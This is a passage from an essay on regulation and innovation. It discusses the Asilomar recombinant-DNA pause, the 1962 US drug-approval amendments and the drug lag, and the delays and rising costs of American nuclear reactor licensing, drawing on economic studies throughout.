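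The rivals fared worse. Gilbert's team, caught up in the Cambridge dispute, had to use a P4 laboratory in Britain and got no further than rat genes. Unusually for work displaced by regulation, the team went abroad for stricter containment rather than laxer rules. At UCSF, a researcher in Goodman's laboratory cloned the rat insulin gene early in 1977 using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the breach in February but kept working with the clones for some weeks before destroying them. An observer who spent three months in Boyer's university laboratory during this period wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Scientists had kept to a moratorium of a few months among colleagues, but some were much less careful about rules that lasted for years while rivals competed for a valuable product.

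Riggs later said that the controversy had influenced the change of plan, and Yi argues that without Asilomar the race might have ended differently. It is less clear that insulin would have arrived sooner. Biologists found in the late 1970s that natural animal genes contain interruptions, called introns, which bacteria cannot remove. Genes taken straight from human chromosomes would therefore have failed in bacteria with or without the rule. Copies made from messenger RNA, which UCSF used for the rat gene, avoid this problem. The rule clearly affected who won and which method they used, but it may have had little effect on the date.

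Restraint also deprived some scientists of credit for their work. Mertz never did the cloning experiment that Berg postponed. In 1973 John Morrow, another student of Berg's, worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into bacteria, and the result helped persuade Stanford that the technique was worth patenting. The patents named only Cohen and Boyer as inventors. Morrow refused to sign a paper giving up any claim, and asked how the university could patent work that the NIH had largely funded. A Stanford official acknowledged in February 1975 that people might wonder about the university's motives, since it was seeking a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow".

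### Rival readings

People usually consider Asilomar a success for caution because scientists stopped to think, agreed on rules and loosened them as the evidence came in. But Grace concludes that the conference probably averted no disaster, because the dangers turned out to be close to non-existent. Guarding against an unlikely catastrophe can still be sensible, and scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known in 1975 that the dangers were so small.

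Berg and Church told Grace that one of the most important benefits was safer laboratories in general. Many of the biochemists then moving into the field had little training in handling germs, and Fredrickson recalls people drawing cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier. Whether better precautions would have been enough against a real danger depends on how much harm a single escape would do. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and safety rules that halve that rate. The rules would halve the problem if the organism caused stomach aches, but they would only delay the disaster by about a month if a single escape would destroy civilisation.

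The National Library of Medicine treats the pause as harmless because it was so brief, describing the moratorium as having "slowed progress briefly". That seems fair for the seven months before Asilomar, but less so for the years of containment rules that followed. Berg found it hard to say whether raising the alarm had been worthwhile. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a profile of Berg in Distillations, opens with him not wanting to answer when someone asked whether he regretted it.

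Critics see Asilomar as a way for scientists to keep control of their own field. Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of people and the use of the technique in weapons. Berg told Grace that the participants had no control over germ warfare, and that it seemed better to deal with the immediate problem than with every ethical question at once. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT, but did not after he proposed discussing eugenics and who should direct research. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

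The critics have good evidence about motive, because participants said openly that they wanted to avoid outside regulation. Their case is weaker for the years after 1975, when the NIH held public hearings, Cambridge residents questioned scientists at length, and non-scientists eventually filled a third of the seats on the NIH advisory committee. The narrow agenda helps explain why the pause was short. A meeting that also had to settle eugenics and biological warfare would probably not have finished in four days. Governments were dealing with weapons separately, and *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after Asilomar.

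Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025 shifted attention from whether the scientists had judged the risk correctly to what kind of precedent they had set. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) places Asilomar's legacy more in its approach to scientific self-regulation than in any particular rule. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes researchers as both excited and terrified, but Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who spoke at the conference, told Connecticut Public (2025) that they were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work". In 1975 a funder turned the participants' statement into rules within a day. The anniversary summit, "The Spirit of Asilomar", produced statements called "entreaties", which the organisers would publish if at least 30 participants signed them, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*.

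Grace wrote the case study to learn whether Asilomar was a fair comparison for efforts to reduce the risks of AI. Both dealt with a new danger that was hard to assess, and for which learning by trial and error could be disastrous. But at Asilomar, many of the field's most eminent scientists led the effort, and the risks came from experiments people could already do, with little attention to anything more than five years away. Grace also doubted whether the same group would have shut down a large part of its own science if the danger had looked serious but unproven. Scientists tended to believe that their own experiments were safe and other people's were not, and Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if the work had been his own.

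In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly or easier to spread, and asked scientists who already had money for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause lasted until December 2017, over five times as long as the one between the Berg letter and Asilomar, although the NIH exempted some projects. It was narrower than the earlier moratorium, covering work on three kinds of virus, and it was started by the government instead of researchers. After Asilomar, officials loosened the rules as experience showed that the feared organisms were not appearing. But in 2017 nobody could say that a more transmissible influenza virus was harmless, so the government replaced the pause with a review of each risky proposal before funding it.

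## Drug approval after 1962 and the burden of proof

Medicine has an older and much larger version of the case-by-case review that replaced the virus research pause in 2017. Since 1938, American companies have had to get each new drug past the FDA before selling it. Congress made that review far more demanding in 1962, and over the next five years companies introduced fewer than half as many new drugs as in the previous five. Because the 1962 law is still in force, it offers evidence of how a permanent rule affects a field, which a moratorium of a few months cannot provide.

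### What Congress changed

*The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* reports that 105 people died in 1937 after taking elixir sulfanilamide, an antibacterial medicine that a Tennessee company had dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze. Congress responded with the 1938 law, which required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it. If the FDA did not object within sixty days, the company could start selling the drug.

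The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 began as an effort to lower drug prices. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on neglected drugs, Senator Estes Kefauver's bill lacked support until the thalidomide disaster. Pregnant women in Europe and Australia had taken thalidomide for morning sickness, and thousands of their children were born with missing limbs or other damage. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data. Each request restarted the agency's sixty-day review period. Reformers argued that the country could not keep relying on the heroism of individual reviewers (Kapczynski 2018, *Dangerous Times*). Congress passed a heavily revised version of the bill in October 1962.

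The amendments made four main changes.

- Companies had to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug worked.
- Companies could no longer hand experimental drugs freely to qualified doctors. Before testing a drug on people, they had to send the FDA their animal results and a plan for the trials.
- The FDA gained control over the claims in advertisements for prescription drugs.
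- A drug no longer won approval by default when the sixty days ran out.

Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975), point out that the new requirements would not have prevented a disaster like thalidomide. The main problem with thalidomide was safety, which the 1938 law already covered.

The end of approval by default shifted the burden of proof. Under the old law, a company had to supply evidence of safety, but the drug was approved unless the FDA found a reason to object before the deadline. After 1962, the company had to convince the agency and wait for its answer. Average approval times rose from about 7 months before 1962 to 27 months from 1967 on, according to estimates used in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978).

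A deadline does little if missing it has no consequence. In 1984 Congress gave the FDA 180 days to decide on each generic drug (a copy of a medicine whose patent has expired), but nothing happened if the agency was late. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports that by 2015 the median approval took 42 months.

A company may still begin human trials thirty days after filing its plan unless the FDA stops it. The 1962 law therefore required the FDA's approval before a company could sell a drug, but relied on something closer to a stop order for testing one.

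### What a drug has to pass

Human trials come in phases. Kapczynski, citing Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, *Reputation and Power* (2010), credits FDA officials with inventing them.

- In Phase I, a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose and see how the body handles it.
- In Phase II, up to several hundred patients take it, and researchers look for early signs that it works.
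- In Phase III, researchers compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, usually choosing at random who gets which.

The company then applies for approval. Applications routinely run to hundreds of thousands of pages, and FDA reviewers can rerun the analyses or ask for more data. After approval, Phase IV trials look for rarer side effects or new uses. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* (2026) puts the whole process at 10 to 15 years, with about one in ten drugs that enter Phase I winning approval.

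Proving that a drug works is expensive because many patients recover without treatment. Suppose half of patients recover on a placebo, and researchers want a trial that gives a useless drug only a 2.5 per cent chance of passing and a good one an 80 per cent chance. If the drug raises the recovery rate to 90 per cent, the trial needs about 20 patients in each group. If the drug raises it only to 60 per cent, the trial needs about 390. It is therefore much easier to prove that a strong antibiotic works than to prove the same of a heart drug that helps one extra patient in ten.

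### Peltzman's estimate

Sam Peltzman's 1973 projection is the best-known estimate of how much the law reduced the number of new drugs. In his model, companies develop new drugs in response to demand, after a lag. He measured demand by such things as the number of prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors. He fitted the model to the years from 1948 to 1962, then used it to predict how many new chemical entities (drugs whose active ingredient nobody had marketed before) would have appeared afterwards without the law.

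According to Mulligan, Peltzman's model predicted 41 new drugs a year after the 1962 amendments, but companies introduced only 16. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments, which is 25 drugs a year, or about 60 per cent of the predicted number. According to Reason magazine's summary of the study, he also cited evidence that the law had lengthened drug development by at least two years.

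A fall in the number of new drugs could still be good for patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of a typical new drug should have started well and then dropped as doctors learned the truth. Sales of new drugs should then have held up better once the FDA was checking effectiveness, but they did not. Peltzman also used evaluations by hospitals, state welfare agencies' panels and the American Medical Association, which suggested that fewer than a tenth of new drugs were ineffective both before and after the law.

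Peltzman then weighed the money that patients no longer wasted on bad drugs against the benefits they lost from good ones, and found a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases. Critics of the FDA still rely on this result. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (2026) cites it as evidence that regulatory delay kills people.

The model's weakness, as Grabowski and colleagues object, is that it included only demand, so anything else that reduced the supply of new drugs after 1962 counted as an effect of the law. Thalidomide itself had frightened doctors, patients and companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing for the next couple of years". A scientist at the drug company Eli Lilly argued that companies would have adopted better and more expensive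 safety tests without the law, to protect themselves.

### Other explanations for the fall

Research was becoming less productive before Congress acted. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that the number of new drugs American companies discovered per research dollar fell by about 10 per cent a year between 1954 and 1960. The number of new drugs stayed high because companies were spending much more on research, but then it dropped abruptly. Congress passed the law in October 1962, but these economists count the whole of that year as coming after it, so any fall in the first nine months must have had another cause, such as the news about thalidomide.

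The FDA's first defence was that the industry had lost only unimportant drugs. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said in 1974 that the number of truly important new drugs had been fairly stable for 22 years. Experts never agreed on which drugs were important, but most academic lists showed a decline, as did at least one earlier FDA ranking. Sales figures also suggest a decline. The last column of this table is the share of sales divided by the number of drugs.

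| Period | New chemical entities introduced | Their share of US prescription drug sales | Average share per new drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–61 | 233 | 20.0% | 0.09% |
| 1962–66 | 93 | 8.6% | 0.09% |
| 1967–71 | 76 | 5.5% | 0.07% |

If the law had mostly removed trivial drugs, the remaining drugs should have had larger market shares on average, but they did not. Sales are an imperfect guide to medical value, though, particularly for years such as 1960, when the FDA had little control over advertising and a heavily promoted drug that did nothing could have sold well.

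Schmidt's other explanation was that companies everywhere had used up the easier discoveries. New drugs were becoming rarer in Britain, France and Germany too. The economist Martin Baily had tried to separate the effect of this depletion from that of regulation using only American data. He measured depletion by the number of drugs introduced over the previous seven years. Both causes seemed to matter in data up to 1969. But when Grabowski and colleagues added five more years, the effect of depletion almost vanished, which suggests that Baily's measure of it was unreliable.

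Britain provides a comparison with the United States. Its medicine was of similar quality, and British patients had taken thalidomide, so fear of new drugs should have been at least as strong there. A British committee began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale in 1963, but companies did not have to prove effectiveness until 1971. For most of the 1960s, Britain therefore had rules similar to those the United States had abandoned in 1962.

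Grabowski and colleagues counted a drug for a country only if laboratories there discovered it and companies then introduced it there. Including every drug sold in Britain would have been misleading, because many were American discoveries and a slowdown in American laboratories would have reduced the British total. The researchers divided each country's count by what the industry had spent on research there about five years earlier.

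| Years | New drugs per $1 million of US research | New drugs per $1 million of British research |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

The amounts are in 1963 dollars. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, productivity fell by a factor of about 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. If American productivity would otherwise have followed the British path, the additional American decline was by a factor of about 2.1 (5.9 / 2.8).

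A regression gives a similar answer. In simplified form, it was

log(N/E) = a + bD + cT,

where N is the number of new drugs, E is research spending, D is 0 up to 1961 and 1 afterwards, and T is the number of years since 1960. Grabowski and colleagues fixed c at −0.15, the British rate of decline, and estimated b as −0.85. Since e^0.85 is about 2.3, the law multiplied the research cost of each new drug by about 2.3. Other versions of the model gave figures down to 1.8. They conclude that the law probably at least doubled the cost of a new drug, and that it accounted for more than a third of the total increase.

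They designed the comparison to understate the law's effect. It treats the entire British decline as unrelated to regulation, although Britain tightened its own rules in 1963 and British companies also developed drugs for the American market. But the British figures cover only two years before the law, 1960 and 1961, and if those happened to be unusually good years in America, the estimate is too high. Later figures still support the estimate. After Britain began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1971, its productivity fell by 58 per cent between the last two periods in the table, compared with 26 per cent in the United States.

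These results imply a smaller loss than Peltzman estimated. If each drug's cost had been lower by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, the same research spending would have produced 29 to 37 new drugs a year instead of 16. By this estimate, the law prevented 13 to 21 drugs a year, compared with Peltzman's 25. This calculation is rough because it applies a result about American discoveries to every drug on the American market. It also leaves out any research that companies abandoned because it no longer paid.

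The law seems to have raised costs in a single large jump rather than steadily over time. Most of the extra decline in American productivity, compared with Britain's, had happened by 1962–66, and after that American productivity fell no faster than Britain's.

### The drug lag

Clinical pharmacologist William Wardell (1973) found in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* that between 1962 and 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. People called the American delay the "drug lag".

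Propranolol, a drug for heart disease and high blood pressure, went on sale in Britain about 1965. Wardell and Lasagna report that the FDA approved it three years later, but only for relatively minor uses. Approval for angina, the chest pain that comes from poor blood flow to the heart, took another five years, and in the mid-1970s the FDA still had not approved it for high blood pressure. American doctors could prescribe it for unapproved uses, because the FDA regulates what companies claim and not what doctors prescribe, but the manufacturer could not promote those uses.

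The delay sometimes made treatment more dangerous. Many patients on diuretics (drugs that make the body shed water) also need potassium. American doctors had to use coated potassium tablets that medical journals had linked to serious injuries, while safer slow-release versions were already on sale abroad. Wardell and Lasagna complain that this lasted twelve years, until the FDA approved the first slow-release version in 1975.

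The United States did avoid some harmful drugs. Britain approved ibufenac, an arthritis drug that could damage the liver, and later withdrew it. But Wardell and Lasagna found few such cases, and most serious drug reactions in both countries came from familiar older medicines. They concluded that the United States had lost more than it had gained. Britain could approve drugs sooner partly because it monitored them more closely afterwards, with eighty part-time physicians around the country following up selected reports of side effects.

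Wardell found a much longer lag for heart drugs than for antibiotics, which are easier to prove effective. One would expect this difference if proof of effectiveness was the obstacle. The pattern persisted for decades. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, found that Britain led by 5.1 years for respiratory drugs and 3.2 years for cardiovascular drugs, but only 0.8 years for drugs against infections. The average lag was 1.9 years in both halves of that decade.

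By then the requirement itself could not explain the difference, since Britain had required proof of effectiveness since 1971. The way the FDA applied its rules must have mattered too. For example, it had long been unwilling to accept foreign trials, so a company with good British results might have to repeat the trials in America. The number of drugs available in only one country had become much more even, with 70 available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States.

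The drug lag measures when Americans could buy a drug, not how fast the industry invented new ones. After 1962, American companies increasingly introduced their own discoveries in Britain before introducing them at home, or instead of at home. An American patient might wait years for such a drug, or never get it, even though the industry had already invented it.

### Sixty years of declining productivity

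The longest record of drug research productivity makes the 1962 law look much less important. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues coined the term "Eroom's Law" (Moore's Law backwards) for the decline in the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research. The number halved about every nine years from 1950. Scannell's later essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, puts the total fall by 2010 at roughly a hundredfold.

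A law that doubled the cost of a drug accounts for one of those halvings. Productivity would have fallen to a given level about nine years sooner because of it, but the law could not have caused a decline that began twelve years before it and continued for nearly half a century afterwards. Regulators also added other requirements over the years, and together these could have contributed more than any one law.

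Scannell gives most weight to the industry's past success. When a good drug's patent expires, generic versions often cost about a tenth as much, and a new drug for the same disease has to be better than a cheap one that already works. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and more than 90 per cent by the time of the essay. Companies therefore moved into diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where results in animals are a poor guide to results in patients. Companies also gave up some productive but indefensible methods. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors tried drugs on patients so freely that people would now be horrified.

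The law's effect in the 1960s is still visible against this long decline. At one halving every nine years, productivity would have fallen by a factor of about 1.8 between 1960–61 and 1966–70. In Grabowski's figures, which use a somewhat different measure, it fell by a factor of 2.8 in Britain and 5.9 in the United States. Both declines were steeper than the long-term trend, and the American one was much steeper than the British.

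It is harder to say how long the extra American cost lasted. Britain adopted a similar requirement in 1971, and the FDA's methods influenced regulators around the world, so economists no longer had a country without such a requirement to compare with the United States. The law passes the test of a large effect for roughly a decade. The claim that it held the field back for longer assumes that the extra cost persisted, which is plausible because companies still have to run the trials.

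The number of new drugs per research dollar is also a crude measure. Cockburn (2007), in *Is the Pharmaceutical Industry in a Productivity Crisis?*, points out that it counts a minor drug the same as a major advance and ignores new uses for old drugs. In two of three large groups of medicines that Cockburn and colleagues examined, 70 to 80 per cent of use was for conditions other than the one the FDA first approved them for. Research costs have also risen faster than general inflation, so adjusting spending for general inflation, as is usual, makes the decline look worse.

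The decline stopped around 2010. The FDA had been approving 20 to 30 new drugs a year, and Scannell reports that the number has since roughly doubled, though many of the additional drugs treat rare diseases, so each can help fewer patients. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* attributes part of the longer-term increase to legislation, including the laws that created user fees and faster routes to approval.

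More recent figures show no clear recovery. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) puts the cost of a new drug above $3.5 billion and finds that productivity has stabilised but problems continue. *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity*, by the consulting firm Deloitte, estimates that companies could expect a return on late-stage drugs of 6.8 per cent in 2021, when Covid-19 products raised the figure, and 1.2 per cent in 2022, after the most valuable of those products had left the sample. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP boom* reports that the expected return, excluding the new class of drugs for obesity and diabetes, fell from 3.8 per cent in 2024 to 2.9 per cent in 2025. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026) reports that the number of drugs in development fell by 3.9 per cent to 22,940 at the start of 2026, partly because the data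 company Citeline changed how it counts them. Companies had to prove effectiveness throughout these years, so the requirement alone cannot explain these changes.

### What the evidence is worth

Peltzman treated approval mainly as a filter that keeps bad drugs off the market. Kapczynski argues that its more important function is to get companies to produce reliable evidence that they would not otherwise produce.

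The argument begins with companies' incentives to run trials. A trial can cost many millions of dollars, and once the results are public anyone can use them. A patent gives a company a reason to pay for favourable evidence about its drug, because nobody else can sell it, but the company loses money if it finds unfavourable evidence. A competitor has some reason to look for unfavourable evidence, but would have to share the benefit with every other company selling an alternative. An unregulated market will therefore produce too little evidence, and too much of it will be favourable. Forbidding a company to sell a drug until it has run proper trials gives it a reason to pay for them.

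Antidepressant trials show how large the bias can be. In 2008 researchers compared the FDA's files with medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, or about half. Journals had published 51 of the trials, and 48 of those appeared positive. A doctor who read every published paper would have thought that 94 per cent of trials had succeeded.

Some critics, including the legal scholar Richard Epstein, would let private organisations certify drugs in competition with the FDA. Kapczynski replies that they would lack the money and the right to see the trial data. Cochrane, a respected non-profit group that reviews medical evidence, first reached a largely positive view of the influenza drug Tamiflu. It then spent four years getting unpublished trial data from the manufacturer, and reversed its conclusion. The FDA can demand such data before a drug goes on sale, and its Office of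 New Drugs alone has more than 1,000 staff.

Strict approval could also increase sales by giving buyers a reason to trust drugs. If buyers cannot tell good drugs from bad ones, they will not pay extra for good ones, and honest companies may leave the market, a problem economists call a market for lemons. Grennan and Town's evidence on medical devices fits this argument. Kapczynski doubts that the argument justifies banning unapproved drugs, because a trustworthy label might be enough. The case for a ban is stronger if evidence about the drugs would not exist without one.

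The approval process does not always produce the evidence that matters. The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999, although none of the trials Merck ran to win approval were designed to measure the drug's risk to the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, and nearly 30,000 people brought claims over heart problems. But the main evidence against the drug came from studies Merck had to run to get approval for a new use.

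Kapczynski's argument also weakens Peltzman's case that the law had few benefits. Peltzman judged drugs by their sales and by expert opinion, but doctors and experts can be wrong about a drug when the evidence is biased. Even Wardell and Lasagna, who thought the FDA was doing more harm than good, called the effectiveness requirement "very desirable" and wrote that totally ineffective medicines had become historical curiosities. They objected mainly to how the FDA applied the requirement.

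That complaint still holds, because the value of good evidence does not justify every delay. The active ingredient in a generic drug, for example, has already passed its trials and patients have taken it for years, so doctors learn almost nothing new about whether it works from a long wait for approval. Meanwhile, the wait keeps prices higher. Mulligan cites FDA figures showing that a generic sells for only 6 per cent less than the original when it is the only generic, but 56 per cent less when there are three.

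The required level of proof can also be wrong for a particular disease. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites calculations that the best threshold would give a useless drug a 24 to 28 per cent chance of passing, instead of the usual 2.5 per cent. At 25 per cent, the trial of the drug that raised recovery from 50 to 60 per cent would need about 110 patients in each group instead of 390, but ten times as many useless drugs would pass. Someone with a few months to live might reasonably accept that, but someone with mild high blood pressure would have little reason to, because several cheap drugs already work.

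## Nuclear power and licences whose requirements kept changing

In the 1970s, American regulators kept adding requirements for nuclear reactors during construction, so builders had to alter half-finished plants. A drug, by contrast, stays the same while the FDA reviews it, however long the review takes.

Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reports that utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979, while the average time to build one rose from about seven years to twelve. But there was also an oil crisis, very high interest rates and a serious accident in those years, so the timing alone doesn't show how much of the industry's decline regulation caused.

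### Two approvals for one plant

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted the industry and regulated its safety until 1975, when a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over regulation.

A utility needed two approvals, a construction permit and then an operating licence. To get the permit, it submitted a preliminary safety report, which could describe an unfinished design. Some years into construction, it submitted a final safety report with its application for the licence. The regulator's staff reviewed this second report while construction continued, and often asked for changes. The utility therefore committed most of its money before it knew exactly what plant the regulator would let it run.

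Opponents could take part in public hearings at both stages, and a court ruling in July 1971 gave them much more to argue about (Benson, 2022, *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*). A recent law, the National Environmental Policy Act, required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their decisions. In a case about two reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, a federal appeals court held that the AEC had to write its own assessment for each plant instead of relying on the utility's, and had to consider more than radiation. The AEC did not appeal, and licensing stopped for eighteen months while it worked out how to comply.

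Benson measured how long the agency took over each application.

| Average review time in months | Construction permit | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| Approved before the ruling | 14 | 21 |
| Under review at the time of the ruling | 40 | 46 |
| Filed after the ruling | 33 | 82 |

The ruling probably explains less of the increase than the table suggests. Reviews of construction permits were already getting longer in the late 1960s. Slow applications were also more likely to be pending on the day of the ruling, because they were pending for longer. If half of all applications took 10 months and half took 30, three-quarters of those pending on any given day would be slow. And the new environmental paperwork was a one-off change, but reviews of operating licences kept getting longer throughout the 1970s.

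A utility spent only part of those 82 months waiting for the agency. The review ran alongside construction, so a utility that slowed construction because it was short of money also lengthened its own review. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, where the reviews took extraordinarily long, the owner had suspended construction after applying.

Obstruction at hearings seems to have caused less delay than one might expect. Benson summarises a 1979 study by Cohen, who found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections to construction permits. Purely procedural objections had no detectable effect on timing. However, reviews with objections about preventing or containing accidents took 11 months longer than others begun in the same year. Cohen concluded that the delays came mainly from regulators' uncertainty about whether reactors were safe.

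State governments became a bigger obstacle later, during reviews of operating licences. New York State and Suffolk County fought the Shoreham reactor on the grounds that Long Island could not be evacuated in an emergency. Among applications filed in or after 1975, reviews took about 31 per cent longer where the state government was one standard deviation more active than average.

Benson found that applications failed only when the utility withdrew them. But regulators could still deter utilities. Two abandoned early proposals, at Bodega Bay in California and Ravenswood in New York City, after AEC staff indicated that their chances were poor.

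### How a new requirement spreads through a building site

Charles Komanoff's *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) is the classic account of what happened during construction. IFP's think-tank article *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) quotes it at length. Komanoff counted 21 regulatory guides in 1971 and 143 in 1978. The guides described designs and building methods that the regulator's staff would accept.

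The count exaggerates how much the rules changed. The guides were not binding, and the AEC published the first ones only in November 1970, so many early guides may have explained rules that already existed. Revisions are better evidence of instability, because they changed advice that builders were already following. Benson found that new guides peaked at 36 in 1973 and revisions peaked at 30 in 1978.

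A backfit is a new safety requirement for a reactor that is already licensed or under construction. The best-known example concerns emergency cooling. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so a plant that loses its normal cooling water needs another supply to prevent a meltdown. After scientists criticised the existing systems, the Atomic Energy Commission held eighteen months of hearings, which produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony. It then applied its new standard even to reactors that already had licences. The commission rarely did this with major requirements, but changes to plants under construction were common.

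IFP illustrates the trouble this caused with the example of a pipe that has to pass through a beam. If engineers know the pipe's route in advance, they can design the beam with a hole in it. If a new rule moves the pipe after the beam has arrived, someone has to work out whether cutting a hole would weaken the beam too much. If it would, the engineers have to redesign the pipework, and the new route may get in the way of something else. Other crews wait or move to another part of the site.

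Even a trivial change required paperwork. When two components obstructed each other at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, workers had to record the conflict, send it to an engineer and wait for an approved drawing before they could move one. This took days or weeks, and it happened thousands of times.

A delay also adds interest. Suppose a utility has borrowed $1 billion at 10 per cent to build a plant, and a new rule requires $2 million of extra pipe supports. Removing and replacing finished work costs another $3 million, and paying 500 idle workers $4,000 each for a month adds $2 million. If the plant opens six months late as a result, the utility also pays about $50 million in interest. The change then costs about $57 million in total, compared with $7 million if it had not delayed the opening, so the timing of a requirement can matter more than its content.

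Economists often leave out interest by using overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if someone could build it instantly. In this example, the overnight cost rises by $7 million and excludes the other $50 million.

Some of the lost time had little to do with regulators. In a 1980 survey, workers on nuclear sites reported losing 11 hours a week to missing materials or tools, 8 to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and 5.75 to redoing work. Redoing work, the smallest of the three losses, is the one most directly connected with changing rules. Changing rules also disrupted deliveries and schedules, but ordinary bad management must have caused many of the tool shortages.

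### Whether longer reviews made reactors safer

Early nuclear plant designs had real gaps. Designers had not considered earthquakes until the proposal for a plant at Bodega Bay, close to the San Andreas fault. IFP reports that they also overlooked tornadoes until a utility applied to build where tornadoes were common.

Benson tested whether the extra scrutiny improved safety by counting the reports that 115 reactors had to submit between 1984 and 2020 about events such as unplanned shutdowns and failed safety equipment. Reactors whose operating licences had taken 1 per cent longer to review submitted about 0.4 per cent fewer reports. The average review time grew from 21 months to 82, a factor of 3.9, which corresponds to 42 per cent fewer reports (3.9^−0.4 = 0.58).

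Benson warns that neither this nor the link between state opposition and delay is a causal finding. The comparison controls for each reactor's age and size and its builders' experience, but a cautious utility might both take longer over its application and run its plant more carefully. The length of the construction-permit review had no detectable relationship with later incidents. Reactors also improved greatly after they opened, with the typical reactor submitting 97 per cent fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984. This suggests that how people ran the plants mattered more than how long their licences had taken.

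These reports also mostly concern minor events. Reactor regulation is mainly meant to prevent rare disasters, and a few decades of data from about a hundred reactors provide little evidence of whether it made those disasters rarer.

### What the cost studies measured

American reactors became much more expensive to build. The US Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) covered 75 plants begun between 1966 and 1977. Including interest, and in 1982 dollars, the cost per kilowatt of capacity rose from about $700 for plants begun in 1966–67 to $3,100 for those begun in 1974–75.

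About three-quarters of the increase came from using more labour, materials, equipment and land, and the other quarter came from interest and rising prices during construction. Interest mattered less than in the pipe-support example because inflation was high. In five of the years from 1971 to 1981, inflation exceeded the interest rate on construction loans.

The study could not establish how much of the extra labour and material was due to regulation, because there was no direct measure of regulation. Plants that took longer to build used more of both, but the government economists regarded construction time as a stand-in for things they could not measure, including design changes, backfits and unproductive workers.

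Other estimates tie rising costs more directly to regulation. Komanoff, who analysed the costs of 46 reactors, cites a claim by the Atomic Industrial Forum that changes during the 1970s roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour a plant needed and tripled the engineering. The Forum was an industry group and had an interest in blaming regulators. IFP also cites a 1980 study, which found that regulation introduced between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s had raised the cost of a plant by 176 per cent. Both estimates may include improvements that utilities would have made anyway once engineers understood the risk from earthquakes and fires.

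*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that across 107 American plants, the overnight cost per unit of capacity more than doubled each time the industry's total capacity doubled, whereas most technologies get cheaper with experience.

They then divided the cost of one standard type of plant into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineers, supervisors, planning and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase. The rest came from the materials, equipment and labour that go into the plant itself. Regulation is an obvious possible cause, since somebody has to document each change and check that it complies, but a badly run project also needs more supervisors. The government database behind these figures lists new rules, the industry's reaction to them, rework, inflexible quality checks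 and low morale as causes. The comparison begins in 1976, when regulators had already been tightening their requirements for several years.

Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed about 30 per cent of the increase in the direct cost of the containment building between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and procedures interfering with work on site. Another 30 per cent came from research and development, including a new design with a much thicker steel shell, and the rest from declining performance on site. Some of the new design also served safety, so safety may account for more than 30 per cent. The containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, made up only 3 to 4 per cent of the cost of a plant, but people often misquote the study, as IFP does, as showing that safety regulation caused 30 per cent of the rise in the cost of whole plants. The figure is also weak evidence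 about the 1970s, because four-fifths of the increase came after 1987.

### Management and design

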